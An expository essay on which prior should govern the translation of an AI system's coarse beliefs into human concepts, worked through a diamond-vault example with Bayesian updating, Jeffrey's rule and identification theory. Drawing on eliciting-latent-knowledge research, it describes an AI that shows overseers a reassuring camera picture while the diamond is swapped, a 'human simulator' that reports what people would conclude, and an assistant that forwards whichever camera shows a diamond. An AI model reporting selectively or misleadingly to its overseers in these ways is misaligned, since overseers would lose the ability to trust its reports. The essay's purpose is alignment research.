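# Whose prior governs the translation of a model's beliefs into human concepts

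## What a prior is and why translation needs one

An AI system can hold information about the world in a form that no person would use, and people often want that information restated as an answer to an ordinary question. This restating is called translation. A prior is a probability distribution over ways the world might be, which someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Translation needs a prior because the system's information often leaves the person's question open, and the answer then has to depend on some prior as well.

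Suppose a diamond sits on a pedestal in a vault with a camera pointed at it, and an AI system predicts almost without error whether the camera's screen will show a diamond an hour from now. The owner wants to know whether the diamond itself is in the vault. Usually the screen shows a diamond only when the real one is there, but it would also show one if a thief left a glass copy on the pedestal, or took the stone and fed an old recording to the screen.

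*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a richer version, the SmartVault, in which the AI also operates the building's defences. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good as one that protects it. To predict the picture correctly after a swap, the SmartVault's predictor must have represented the swap somewhere, so the difficulty is getting that information out. The system in the plainer vault tracks only what is on the screen, so it has no further information to get out.

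### Worlds, cells and concepts

A world, written w, is a full description of how things might be, at the finest level of detail under discussion. For the vault, six worlds are enough.

| World | On the pedestal | Camera | Screen shows (X) | Diamond in the vault (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | the diamond | working | a diamond | yes |
| w2 | a glass copy | working | a diamond | no |
| w3 | nothing | bypassed by an old recording | a diamond | no |
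| w4 | nothing | working | an empty pedestal | no |
| w5 | the diamond | lens covered | black | yes |
| w6 | nothing | lens covered | black | no |

The screen shows a coarse variable, X = f(w), which the system tracks and which can take the same value in many different worlds. A cell is the set of all worlds that share one value of X, so w1, w2 and w3 make up the cell "a diamond on the screen". The system's belief, q, is a probability distribution over the values of X, and on a quiet night it might put nearly all the probability on "a diamond". A human concept, H, is a property of worlds that people can ask about. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" is true in w1 and w5 and false in the other four.

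An ontology is the set of variables and categories in which an agent describes the world. The system's ontology here consists of pictures on a screen, while the owner's includes diamonds, thieves and cameras. Much of a human ontology consists of latent variables, which an agent infers and never directly observes. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives trees, rocks and cars as examples, since the eye receives only light. Wentworth adds that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

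Whether something is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. The diamond's location is latent in the same sense for an owner who can see only the screen.

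### What evidence leaves alone

A prior, written π, gives every world a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The vault's owner might think w1 is far more probable than w3 before looking at the screen. A prior is relative to a particular piece of evidence, so what the owner believes after this morning's inspection is the prior for this afternoon's picture.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true:

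π(A | E) = π(A and E) / π(E)

For a fair die, the probability of a six given that the number is even is one sixth divided by one half, or one third. Bayes' rule follows from the definition and relates the two directions of supposing:

π(A | E) = π(E | A) × π(A) / π(E)

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody knows which. Two people see it land heads once, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The one who began with equal confidence in the two possibilities is now 40% sure that the chance is 0.4. The one who began 90% sure that it is 0.4 is still about 86% sure.

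According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a reasoner takes in new evidence in two steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one again. The second step matters most for translation, and it keeps the ratios between the remaining probabilities the same. A person who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another should stay twice as confident.

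In the vault example, a picture of a diamond rules out w4, w5 and w6 and leaves w1, w2 and w3 in the proportions the prior gave them. These proportions are the within-cell weights. Neither the picture nor the system's belief q, which concerns only the picture, carries any information about them. But the answer to the owner's question depends entirely on them, because the diamond is there in w1 and gone in w2 and w3.

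A translation is a rule that takes a system's belief about a coarse variable and returns a probability for a human concept. Any rule that returns a number when the screen shows a diamond sets the weight of w1 relative to w2 and w3 together, whether or not its designer thought about it. An owner who trusts cameras and an owner who was burgled last month can look at the same picture, agree on what the system believes, and still reach different probabilities.

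Some translations don't need a prior. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that records what is at every point in space, alongside a person who thinks of the diamond's location as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A program can search the points, find the diamond and work out which of the person's categories applies. The predictor's description is finer than the question, so it determines the answer. A prior is needed when the system's description is coarser than the question, or when its categories only partly overlap with the person's.

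### Why people want translations at all

The owner cares about the diamond, so asking the system only about things it tracks, such as the screen, would avoid the translation problem without telling the owner what they want to know. The same holds well beyond diamonds. Wentworth starts from the claim that human values mostly concern latent variables: people want others to be happy, including people they will never meet, and a picture of smiling faces is no substitute. Christiano and colleagues list ways in which the sensors could show safe and contented humans when something has gone badly wrong. The data might not come from the camera, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people in view might be actors. An overseer who can ask only what the sensors will show cannot tell these cases from one in which the humans really are safe and contented.

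Present systems also do not keep their information in a readable form. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's language model Claude processes words as long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing words again, and people cannot easily decode the lists. These numbers could still encode familiar categories, but a harder problem arises if the categories themselves differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what individual people want or believe. Such a system's variables may not settle whether a particular person will be content. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, where a person would not recognise the system's internal structure as abstractions of any kind.

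We don't know how common such mismatches are, but some evidence is reassuring. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that people divide the world into similar categories before they hear the words for them. They also note that neural networks appear to contain representations of many human concepts, and that separately trained networks seem largely to converge. These observations make translation look feasible for many everyday concepts, but they don't give someone guarding a diamond a guarantee that it will work for a particular concept in a particular system.

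### Attribution, inference and action

"Translating a model's belief" can mean at least three tasks. None of the works discussed above distinguishes them this way, and the task names are new. The distinction matters because an argument for using a prior in one task can be mistaken for an argument for using it in all of them.

Attribution means saying what the system believes. If someone asks whether the vault system believes the diamond is there, the natural place to look for within-cell weights is in the system's own structure or training, for something that treats recordings and glass copies as rare. There may be no such thing. A system that tracks only the screen may have no belief about the diamond, in which case any number the owner supplies expresses the owner's belief.

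Existing definitions are of limited help here. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it names the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. To keep honesty well defined, they assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the environment it describes, and they ask what honesty would mean for a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what a model knows, but they list signs of knowledge, including that some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation helps explain why the model performs well. The screen-tracking system might pass that test for the diamond in a vault where nobody ever tampers with anything, which would make it hard to say whether the system was tracking the diamond or the picture.

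Inference means deciding what people should believe given the system's state, so it treats the system as an instrument. A doctor can use a thermometer to help diagnose flu even though the thermometer has no beliefs about flu. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". An agent that learns of the fault should stop repeating the reading and rely on its prior probability for wind, or on the other measurements. Similarly, an owner who has heard that thieves in the area are replaying old camera footage should give w3 more weight than before, even if nothing in the system's training reflects the news. For inference, the system's own prior deserves special weight only to the extent that there is reason to think it well informed.

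Action means deciding what an assistant should act on. Suppose the assistant can call the police while the owner is asleep. A false alarm and a missed theft do different amounts of harm, which affects which act is best but is not by itself a reason to change the probabilities. A different prior may be needed because the assistant acts for somebody. It could defer to the owner's view of how likely tampering is, or it could use a better-informed view, because the owner wants to keep the diamond and would not want the assistant to act on a mistaken belief about cameras. The two views can lead to different decisions about whether to call the police.

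So the three tasks can require different priors, even in one building on one night. The system's training may have made recordings look rare, the news may make them look common, and the owner may not have heard the news.

### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to use the same prior. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is rationally permissible, where coherence requires at least obeying the laws of probability. On this view, two owners can weigh w1 against w3 differently without either making a mistake.

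Objective Bayesians hold that a given body of evidence determines a single rational prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require priors to be free from bias as well as coherent, often through a principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. If all we know about a die is that it is symmetrical, objective Bayesians require a probability of one sixth for each face, which subjective Bayesians allow but do not require.

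### Where the question came from

The worry about mismatched ontologies predates the current wave of AI systems. Christiano and colleagues name Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, as the first write-up they know of. In 2020 Wentworth asked which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model. Such functions may not exist. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but if an assistant's model contains no ghosts, nothing in it corresponds to what the person wants. Wentworth saw a dilemma between using the human's model, which may predict badly, and using a better one, which may lack the human's concepts.

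In 2021, Paul Christiano worked on the case where an AI and a person model the world with different sets of states. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published that December by the Alignment Research Center, contrasts two ways a trained system might answer questions. A "direct translator" puts the system's own picture of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the same video. The two agree wherever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases alone cannot be relied on to produce a direct translator. However, the report counts an answer as a failure only if the model knows better, so the plain vault, where the system tracks only the screen, falls outside its main concern.

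Later work has made parts of the problem precise. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to observable events, and ask when one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be functions of the other's. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. They keep the assumption that people and the system share one set of variables, so the obstacle exists even when their ontologies match.

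## How a coarse belief becomes a claim about a human concept

The vault's owner wants a probability that the diamond is in the vault, but the system can provide only a belief about the screen. A short formula converts that belief into that probability and shows where the prior enters the calculation.

### When the system is certain about the screen

Suppose the system is certain that the coarse variable has the value x. Every world outside that cell then drops out, and the definition of conditional probability gives

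π(H | X = x) = (prior weight of the worlds in the cell where H is true) / (prior weight of the whole cell)

So the translation is the share of the cell's prior weight that lies in H. Multiplying every weight in the cell by the same positive number leaves this share unchanged, so the translation doesn't depend on how probable the owner thought the picture was beforehand. But the share is defined only if the cell has some weight. If the owner had given a black screen a probability of zero, they would have no translation when the screen went black.

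If H is true in every world in the cell, the share is one whatever the weights are, and if H is false in all of them, the share is zero. In any other cell, the share can be any number between zero and one, depending on the prior. For example, if the prior puts 30% of the cell's weight on a world where the diamond is there and the rest on a world where it is gone, the share is 0.3.

A vault with four worlds is small enough to work through by hand. This version leaves out the glass copy and the covered lens, and adds a world where a thief has switched the screen to a recording but has not yet taken the stone.

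| World | Screen shows (X) | Diamond in the vault (H) | Owner's prior | System's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera intact | a diamond | yes | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with | a diamond | yes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Diamond absent, camera tampered with | a diamond | no | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Diamond absent, camera intact | an empty pedestal | no | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The last column supposes that the system learned about vaults from records full of burglaries, and that it represents tampering somewhere inside. When the screen shows a diamond, the owner's prior gives

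(0.90 + 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.91 / 0.92 ≈ 0.989

and the system's prior gives

(0.40 + 0.05) / (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.45) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50

Given the same picture, one prior leads to near certainty and the other to a probability of about one half. Yet the owner had expected the screen to show a diamond with probability 0.92, and the system had expected it with probability 0.90. Someone who compared only these forecasts would conclude that the two priors nearly agreed.

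### When the system's belief comes in degrees

Systems are often unsure what the coarse variable will be. Suppose q gives 0.8 to a diamond on the screen an hour from now and 0.2 to an empty pedestal. Each cell then has its own translation, and the answer is their average, weighted by how probable the system takes each cell to be:

probability of H = Σx q(x) × π(H | X = x)

Σx means "add up over every value of x". An empty pedestal on the screen adds nothing to the sum, because the diamond is gone in the only world that produces it. The owner's prior therefore gives 0.8 × 0.989, or 0.791, and the system's gives 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.40. An assistant that called the police whenever the probability that the diamond is there fell below one half would call them under the system's prior but not under the owner's.

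The prior has no effect on this sum exactly when every cell with positive weight under q lies entirely inside or entirely outside H. If any of those cells straddles the boundary of H, changing the prior's weights within that cell can change the sum.

The sum is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 for evidence that changes how probable something is without making it certain. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell has all the weight. Jeffrey's rule relies on rigidity, which means that the weights of the cells change but the within-cell weights stay as they were in the prior. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, notes that Jeffrey called the process "probability kinematics", by analogy with mechanics, because it conserves conditional probabilities.

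By a theorem in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022), Jeffrey's rule is equivalent to the condition that the weights within each cell stay as they were in the prior. Under any distribution over worlds, the probability of H is the sum, over the cells, of each cell's probability times the probability of H within it. If the within-cell weights are unchanged, the second factor comes from the prior, and the sum is Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, applying the rule to "H is true and X = x" gives q(x) × π(H | X = x), and dividing by q(x) gives the prior probability of H within that cell.

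In the vault, the system's belief lowers the owner's weight for the diamond cell from 0.92 to 0.8, so the weight of every world in the cell shrinks by the same factor. The world where the diamond is present and the camera is intact falls from a weight of 0.90 to about 0.783, and each of the two worlds with tampering falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The weight of the world with the empty pedestal rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

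The case for rigidity is that q concerns only the cells, so shifting weight inside them would add information that nobody has received. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) recall a mathematical version of this argument in *Updating Probabilities*. Among all distributions with the new cell weights, Jeffrey's rule picks the one closest to the prior in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

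But sometimes people have received such information. Suppose the system's confidence drops to 0.8 because the video signal is flickering, and signals flicker more often when someone has tampered with the camera. The flicker is also evidence about the worlds inside the diamond cell, so an owner who knows about it should give tampering more weight. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* points out that Jeffrey denied that rigidity holds in general.

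Jeffrey's rule also treats q as the final probability for the screen. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares it with a rule named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which multiplies an uncertain report into the prior as further evidence. The paper suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits correcting a belief and Pearl's suits improving one. A report of 50% changes nothing under Pearl's rule, whereas under Jeffrey's a report changes nothing only if it matches what the person already thought.

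The result can depend heavily on whether the system's belief about the screen replaces the owner's or is combined with it. If the system's 80% probability of a diamond on the screen replaces the owner's 92%, the probability that the diamond is in the vault is 0.791. If the owner instead treats the 80% as four-to-one evidence for a diamond on the screen, the probability of a diamond on the screen rises to 0.979, and the probability that the diamond is in the vault rises to 0.968. Both calculations use the owner's weights within each cell and differ only in the probabilities of the cells. Jeffrey's rule, which replaces the owner's cell probabilities, is the natural one for attribution because the system's belief about the screen is q. For inference, it fits if the system has already taken into account whatever the owner knows about the screen. An owner with independent information about the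 screen has a reason to combine it with the system's belief.

### What the answer can be without a prior

An owner who declines to choose any within-cell weights can still put limits on the answer:

lower bound = the sum of q(x) over the cells that lie wholly inside H

upper bound = the sum of q(x) over the cells that contain at least one world where H is true

No cell in the four-world vault lies wholly inside H, so the lower bound is 0. Only the diamond cell contains worlds where the diamond is present, so the upper bound is 0.8. Every number in between is the translation under some prior, but reaching either bound requires a prior that gives some worlds zero weight. The range is wide, but no prior can turn this belief into a 90% probability that the diamond is there.

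The width of the range is the total weight that q puts on straddling cells, so making the coarse variable finer can shrink it. Suppose the system also tracks a seal that breaks whenever someone tampers with the camera. If q gives 0.7 to a diamond on the screen with the seal intact, 0.1 to a diamond on the screen with the seal broken, and 0.2 to an empty pedestal, the range is 0.7 to 0.8.

The two bounds are called "belief" and "plausibility" in Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents evidence by putting weight on sets of possibilities without dividing it among their members. The belief in H is the total weight on sets wholly inside H, and the plausibility of H is the total weight on sets that overlap H. If each cell carries the weight q(x), the belief in the diamond's presence is 0 and its plausibility is 0.8. The belief in the diamond's absence is only 0.2, so a belief of 0 in its presence,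 in this technical sense, does not mean that the diamond is probably gone.

Wagner connects the theory to Jeffrey's rule by generalising the rule to evidence that gives only lower bounds of this kind. The ordinary rule is the special case in which the weighted sets do not overlap. Cells never overlap, because X takes exactly one value in each world.

The range also limits how far two priors can disagree. If π and π′ are the priors, then

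gap between their translations ≤ Σx q(x) × |π(H | X = x) − π′(H | X = x)|

Cells wholly inside or outside H contribute nothing to the sum, so the gap can never exceed the width of the range. In the vault, only one cell straddles the boundary of H, and the gap is 0.8 × 0.489, or about 0.391. With several straddling cells, the gap could be smaller than the sum, because an owner might be more hopeful than the system about one picture and less hopeful about another.

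A tighter limit applies if the priors are fairly similar inside each cell. If their odds on H differ by at most a factor of k within any straddling cell, then in the worst case one prior's odds are √k to 1 and the other's are 1 to √k. The gap is therefore at most (√k − 1) / (√k + 1) times the width of the range, which is 17% of the width for a factor of two and 52% for a factor of ten. In the vault example, the owner's odds are 91 to 1 and the system's are even, so they differ by a factor of 91.

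Similarity across the whole set of worlds gives much less protection. Suppose the owner and a neighbour disagree only about what a black screen would mean. The owner gives probability 0.0009 to a covered lens with the diamond present and 0.0001 to a covered lens with the diamond gone, and the neighbour swaps the two figures. Their probabilities for any world differ by at most 0.0008. But if the screen goes black, the owner thinks the diamond is there with probability 0.9 and the neighbour with probability 0.1. A tiny disagreement can become a large one in a rare cell, and an owner is especially likely to want a translation when something unusual has happened.

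### Whether the system has weights of its own

If a system's internal model distinguishes a real diamond from a recording of one and gives each a probability, the system has its own within-cell weights and a definite belief about the diamond. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up by the Alignment Research Center to its report on eliciting latent knowledge, concerns a predictor of this kind.

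Translating such a system's belief with anyone else's weights would misreport it. When q gives 0.8 to a diamond on the screen, the system in the table believes with probability 0.40 that the diamond is in the vault. Under the definition that Friedl and colleagues use, its honest answer is therefore "no", while the owner's weights would produce "yes". If the system were certain of a diamond on the screen, its probability would be exactly 0.50. Both answers would then be honest under the definition, which requires only that no other answer be more probable.

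Other systems may have no weights inside a cell. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report something close to this in models of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They adapted each model to many small artificial datasets whose labels depended only on the position on the board, and studied how it extended the labels to new games. A model that reasoned from the position should treat two games alike if they have reached the same position, and should typically treat them differently if they have not. The models tended instead to treat games alike when they had the same legal next moves. Different positions can allow the same moves, so for such a model the legal moves would be the coarse variable, and they may not determine whether a human concept such as "the disc in this corner is black" applies.

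This evidence concerns how the models generalise, so it does not rule out that they hold some information about the board. Vafa and colleagues note that several descriptions of a position may all be predictable from a model's internal representation. The usual tests then cannot tell which description the model uses, so a real system may be hard to classify.

If a system has no within-cell weights, the full range is the only answer that adds nothing to its belief. Any single figure, such as the owner's 0.791, requires weights from another source.

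Suppose a system in between believes that 10% of the diamonds on the screen come from tampered cameras, but has no view on how often the thief has already taken the stone. Within the diamond cell, this belief limits the probability that the diamond is present to between 0.9 and 1. With q at 0.8, the range for the whole question narrows from 0–0.8 to 0.72–0.8. That may be all the owner needs, even though the system has no exact probability for the diamond's presence.

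### How the report came about

Conditioning on X = x works because the world alone determines what the screen shows. Many reports also depend on a choice, and knowing that such a report is true is not enough.

The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known example. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The report "not door 3" leaves two worlds with equal prior weights, so plain conditioning gives each a probability of one half, and you would have no reason to switch to door 2.

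The mistake is to ignore how the host chooses. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and opens door 3 with some probability b. So

probability that the car is behind door 1 = (1/3 × b) / (1/3 × b + 1/3) = b / (1 + b)

If the host chooses at random, b = 1/2, so door 1 has the car with probability one third and switching wins two times in three. Plain conditioning is correct only if b = 1. Even then, it would fail if the host opened door 2, because a host with b = 1 opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3.

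Plain conditioning works under a condition statisticians call coarsening at random, which requires every world compatible with a report to be equally likely to produce it. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds under every prior if and only if the possible reports never overlap, which means the report is a function of the world. The values of a coarse variable X = f(w) never overlap, so it always meets the condition. Monty's reports do overlap, because the world with the car behind door 1 is compatible with both of them. When there are only two possible reports and they overlap, the condition fails unless the overlap has probability zero or one.

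*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives another example, in which someone rolls a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", tossing a coin to choose between them if the number is 3 or 4. If the announcement is "1, 2, 3 or 4", plain conditioning gives a probability of one half that the number is 1 or 2. The correct probability is two thirds, because a 1 or a 2 always produces that announcement, while a 3 or a 4 produces it only half the time.

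An assistant that chooses which of several true things to tell the vault's owner is in much the same position as Monty. Suppose the vault has two cameras and the assistant forwards one picture. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always satisfies the condition, which is to pick a sensor without regard to the state of the world and report its reading. An assistant that prefers whichever camera shows a diamond violates the condition, and an owner who takes its pictures at face value will be too confident that the diamond is there.

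The problem returns with graded beliefs even when X is a function of the world, because the world's value of X does not determine how confident the system is in it. Grünwald and Halpern extend the condition to Jeffrey's rule and find that the rule is right when every world within a cell is equally likely to produce the report. They also assume that the report is accurate. In the vault example, this means that a diamond appears on the screen in 80% of the cases where the system gives it a probability of 0.8.

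The flickering signal violates the condition, although the report remains accurate. Suppose that, within the diamond cell, a tampered camera is thirty times as likely as an intact one to make the system report 0.8. The owner's weights of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.01 then become proportional to 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. The share of the cell in which the diamond is present falls from 0.989 to 0.80, and the answer falls from 0.791 to 0.64.

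In practice, people often do not know how a report came about. In a longer version of their paper, Grünwald and Halpern discuss drug trials in which some patients drop out, so the only report about them is that there is no measurement. Analysts can fill the gap by assuming that the drug affected the dropouts and the remaining patients alike, which is a form of coarsening at random. In one real trial, physicians judged that the drug had affected the two groups very differently. Grünwald and Halpern also cite a proof by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that, if the number of possible reports is finite, a record of the reports alone can never refute the assumption of coarsening at random.

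One response, proposed by de Cooman and Zaffalon in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, is to assume nothing about the process. In their example, 1% of patients have a disease, a medical test settles whether a patient has it, and one patient's result is missing. Plain conditioning keeps the probability of disease at 1%. But if only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. With no information about why results go missing, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The same approach is more useful to Monty's contestant. If b is unknown, the probability for door 1 is between zero and one half, so switching never lowers the chance of winning. For the patient, de Cooman and Zaffalon see no way to narrow the range except to find out how the test loses results.

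## What further observation can and cannot settle

When two people translate the same belief differently, more data can help them agree only if it distinguishes between worlds in the same cell, which data about the coarse variable can never do.

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be any body of data whose probability depends on the world only through X. All the worlds in the cell X = x then give D the same probability, L(D, x). For any two of them, w and w′, Bayes' rule gives

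π(w | D) / π(w′ | D) = [L(D, x) × π(w)] / [L(D, x) × π(w′)] = π(w) / π(w′)

As long as L(D, x) is above zero, it cancels, and the data leave the ratio unchanged. This holds for every pair of worlds in the cell and for any amount of data, so the within-cell weights never change.

Suppose a guard reads the vault's screen from across the room and misreads it one time in ten, with each error independent of the others. The guard's first report of a diamond raises the owner's probability that the screen shows a diamond from 0.92 to 0.990, and the system's from 0.90 to 0.988. After 1,000 such reports, both probabilities are almost 1. But inside the diamond cell, the odds that the diamond is in the vault are still 91 to 1 under the owner's prior and 1 to 1 under the system's, so the translations remain 0.989 and 0.50.

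The proof assumes that the data depends only on X. Real pictures often depend on more than X, as the flickering signal did, but a system that keeps only the coarse label loses the extra evidence.

### Unidentified parameters

Statisticians call a parameter unidentified if different values of it give every possible dataset the same probability. Economists who work on models with such parameters call the coarse variable the reduced-form parameter and the finer description the structural parameter. Their "identified set" corresponds to a cell. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the prior over cells "revisable" and the within-cell weights "unrevisable".

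*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) gives an example in which researchers see only the whole-number part of each measurement. People usually state their ages this way. If the stated ages in a town average 40, the true average lies between 40 and 41. Ten million more records from similar towns could make the 40 more precise, but they would not show where in that year the true average falls. Someone who answers 40.5 by assuming that birthdays fall evenly through the year gets the extra half entirely from that assumption.

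Jiang traces the general result to the econometrician Dale Poirier's work in 1998 and a later series of papers by the statistician Paul Gustafson. As data accumulates, the posterior (the probabilities after updating) approaches the product of a narrow distribution over the identified parameter and the original conditional prior for everything else. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, gave a rigorous proof and showed that, in large samples, a Bayesian interval built from the most probable values excludes part of the identified set. In the ages example, someone with an even prior over the year from 40 to 41 would report a 90% interval that leaves out a tenth of the year, although the records give no evidence against any of it. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the estimated identified set and information about the conditional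 prior alongside the interval. For a translation, that would mean reporting the range and the within-cell weights with the single number.

Data about X can still change the overall probability of H. The owner gave the diamond's presence a probability of 0.91 before looking at the screen and 0.989 afterwards, because the picture ruled out the empty pedestal. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes the general case. Once the identified parameter is known, the data carries no further information about the unidentified one. But if the prior links the two parameters, learning about the first changes the probabilities for the second.

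This kind of learning can depend entirely on an assumption that the data do not test. Suppose the owner has just moved and thinks the new district is equally likely to be quiet or rough. The owner believes that a diamond on the screen is misleading 1% of the time in a quiet district and 20% of the time in a rough one. If such pictures are equally common in both kinds of district, the owner's probability that the diamond is there is 0.895. Crime figures then show that the district is rough, and the probability falls to 0.80. The figures contain nothing about cameras, so the whole change comes from the owner's assumption linking crime to tampering. A neighbour who saw no such link would not change their answer after seeing the same figures, and no amount of crime data would show which of them was right.

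Florens and Simoni also ask when data can completely settle an unidentified parameter through such a link. They find that in models with finitely many parameters, this requires a degenerate prior, which settles the matter before any data arrives, and they call the result artificial. In some models with infinitely many parameters, they find that it happens naturally.

### Agreement about what comes next

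In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to promise more. It concerns two people who have different priors and observe the same endless stream of data. Let P and Q be their probability distributions over complete streams, and let dₙ measure their disagreement about the future after n observations:

dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| over all future events A

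QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, states that the theorem requires absolute continuity, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If this condition holds, dₙ shrinks to zero with probability one under Q. If it also holds with P and Q exchanged, dₙ also shrinks to zero with probability one under P.

The proof works by tracking the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the observations so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a positive number. Each new observation multiplies it by the ratio of the two people's forecasts for that observation, so once it barely changes, their forecasts must nearly match.

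Without absolute continuity, people may never agree. If one person is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, dₙ stays at 1 forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Even when it holds, merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins for a sceptic who initially gave heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gave it 0.89. Each coin's bias was drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average dₙ was still 0.489 after 500 flips and 0.299 after 2,000.

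A must be an event in the stream of observations, and this limit is important for translation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the conclusion as agreement about "all measurable future events". If the stream contains only pictures, the diamond's location is not one of those events. Once the owner and the system both condition on the screen showing a diamond, their probabilities for every later reading of the screen are the same, but their probabilities for the diamond itself still differ by 0.489.

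The same thing can happen after a long period of real learning. Imagine that someone tosses a coin in another room and calls out the results, and either always tells the truth or always lies. About 70% of the calls are "heads". Two listeners who began with an even spread of belief over the coin's possible biases will both come to expect "heads" with a probability of about 0.7. But an honest caller whose coin lands heads 70% of the time produces the same pattern of calls as a liar whose coin lands heads 30% of the time, so the calls don't change either listener's confidence that the caller is honest. If one began 95% sure and the other 50% sure, they will still disagree about which way the coin is likely to be biased, even though they make the same prediction about the next call.

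### Observations that split cells

To change the within-cell weights, the owner needs an observation that is more probable in some worlds of the cell than in others. Suppose a scale under the pedestal reads "present" with probability 0.99 if the diamond is there and 0.02 if it is not. A reading of "present" then multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5.

| | Odds before the scale | Probability before | After "present" | After "absent" |
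|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's prior | 91 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.9998 | 0.48 |
| System's prior | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A single reading of "present" reduces the gap between the two translations from 0.489 to about 0.02. A reading of "absent" barely reduces it, because the owner goes from near certainty that the diamond is there to serious doubt, while the system goes from doubt to near certainty that it is gone. A second "absent" with an independent error would bring the owner's probability below 0.01 as well. So evidence that splits a cell can resolve the disagreement, but one piece may not be enough.

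These calculations take the scale's error rates for granted. A thief who can feed a recording to the screen might also leave something of the right weight on the pedestal. Let s be the probability that a thief who has taken the diamond has also defeated the scale, and suppose a defeated scale reads "present" 99% of the time. If the diamond is gone, the probability of "present" is now

0.99 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

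If s is one half, this is 0.505, and one reading of "present" raises the system's probability only from 0.50 to 0.66. More readings can rule out the possibility that the diamond is gone and the scale is sound, but they cannot distinguish a real diamond from a theft with a defeated scale. However many times the scale reads "present", the system's odds never exceed 1 / s, or 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. The owner's odds approach 182 to 1, a probability of about 0.995.

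The scale therefore leaves a smaller cell that still contains both kinds of world, and further instruments can shrink it again. Jiang notes that combining independent sets of data amounts to intersecting the regions that each leaves open. With a camera, a scale and a guard dog, only thefts that get past all three remain. How much weight these thefts deserve depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If a thief who beats the camera has a one in two chance of beating the scale and, independently, a one in two chance of getting past the dog, only a quarter of the thefts that fool the camera remain. If any thief who can beat the scale can also get past the dog, the dog rules out no further thefts. Christiano's proposal to look for better observations therefore depends on finding instruments that do not all fail against the same thieves.

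### Allowing every set of weights

When nobody can find an observation that splits the cell, one option is to stop choosing weights within it. Giacomini and Kitagawa fix a single prior over the cells, update it on the data, and combine the result with every possible set of within-cell weights, which the data cannot revise. This gives a lowest and a highest probability for any claim. These are the bounds of the prior-free range, calculated with the updated cell probabilities in place of q. If the lowest probability is 60%, the claim is at least 60% probable whatever the within-cell weights are.

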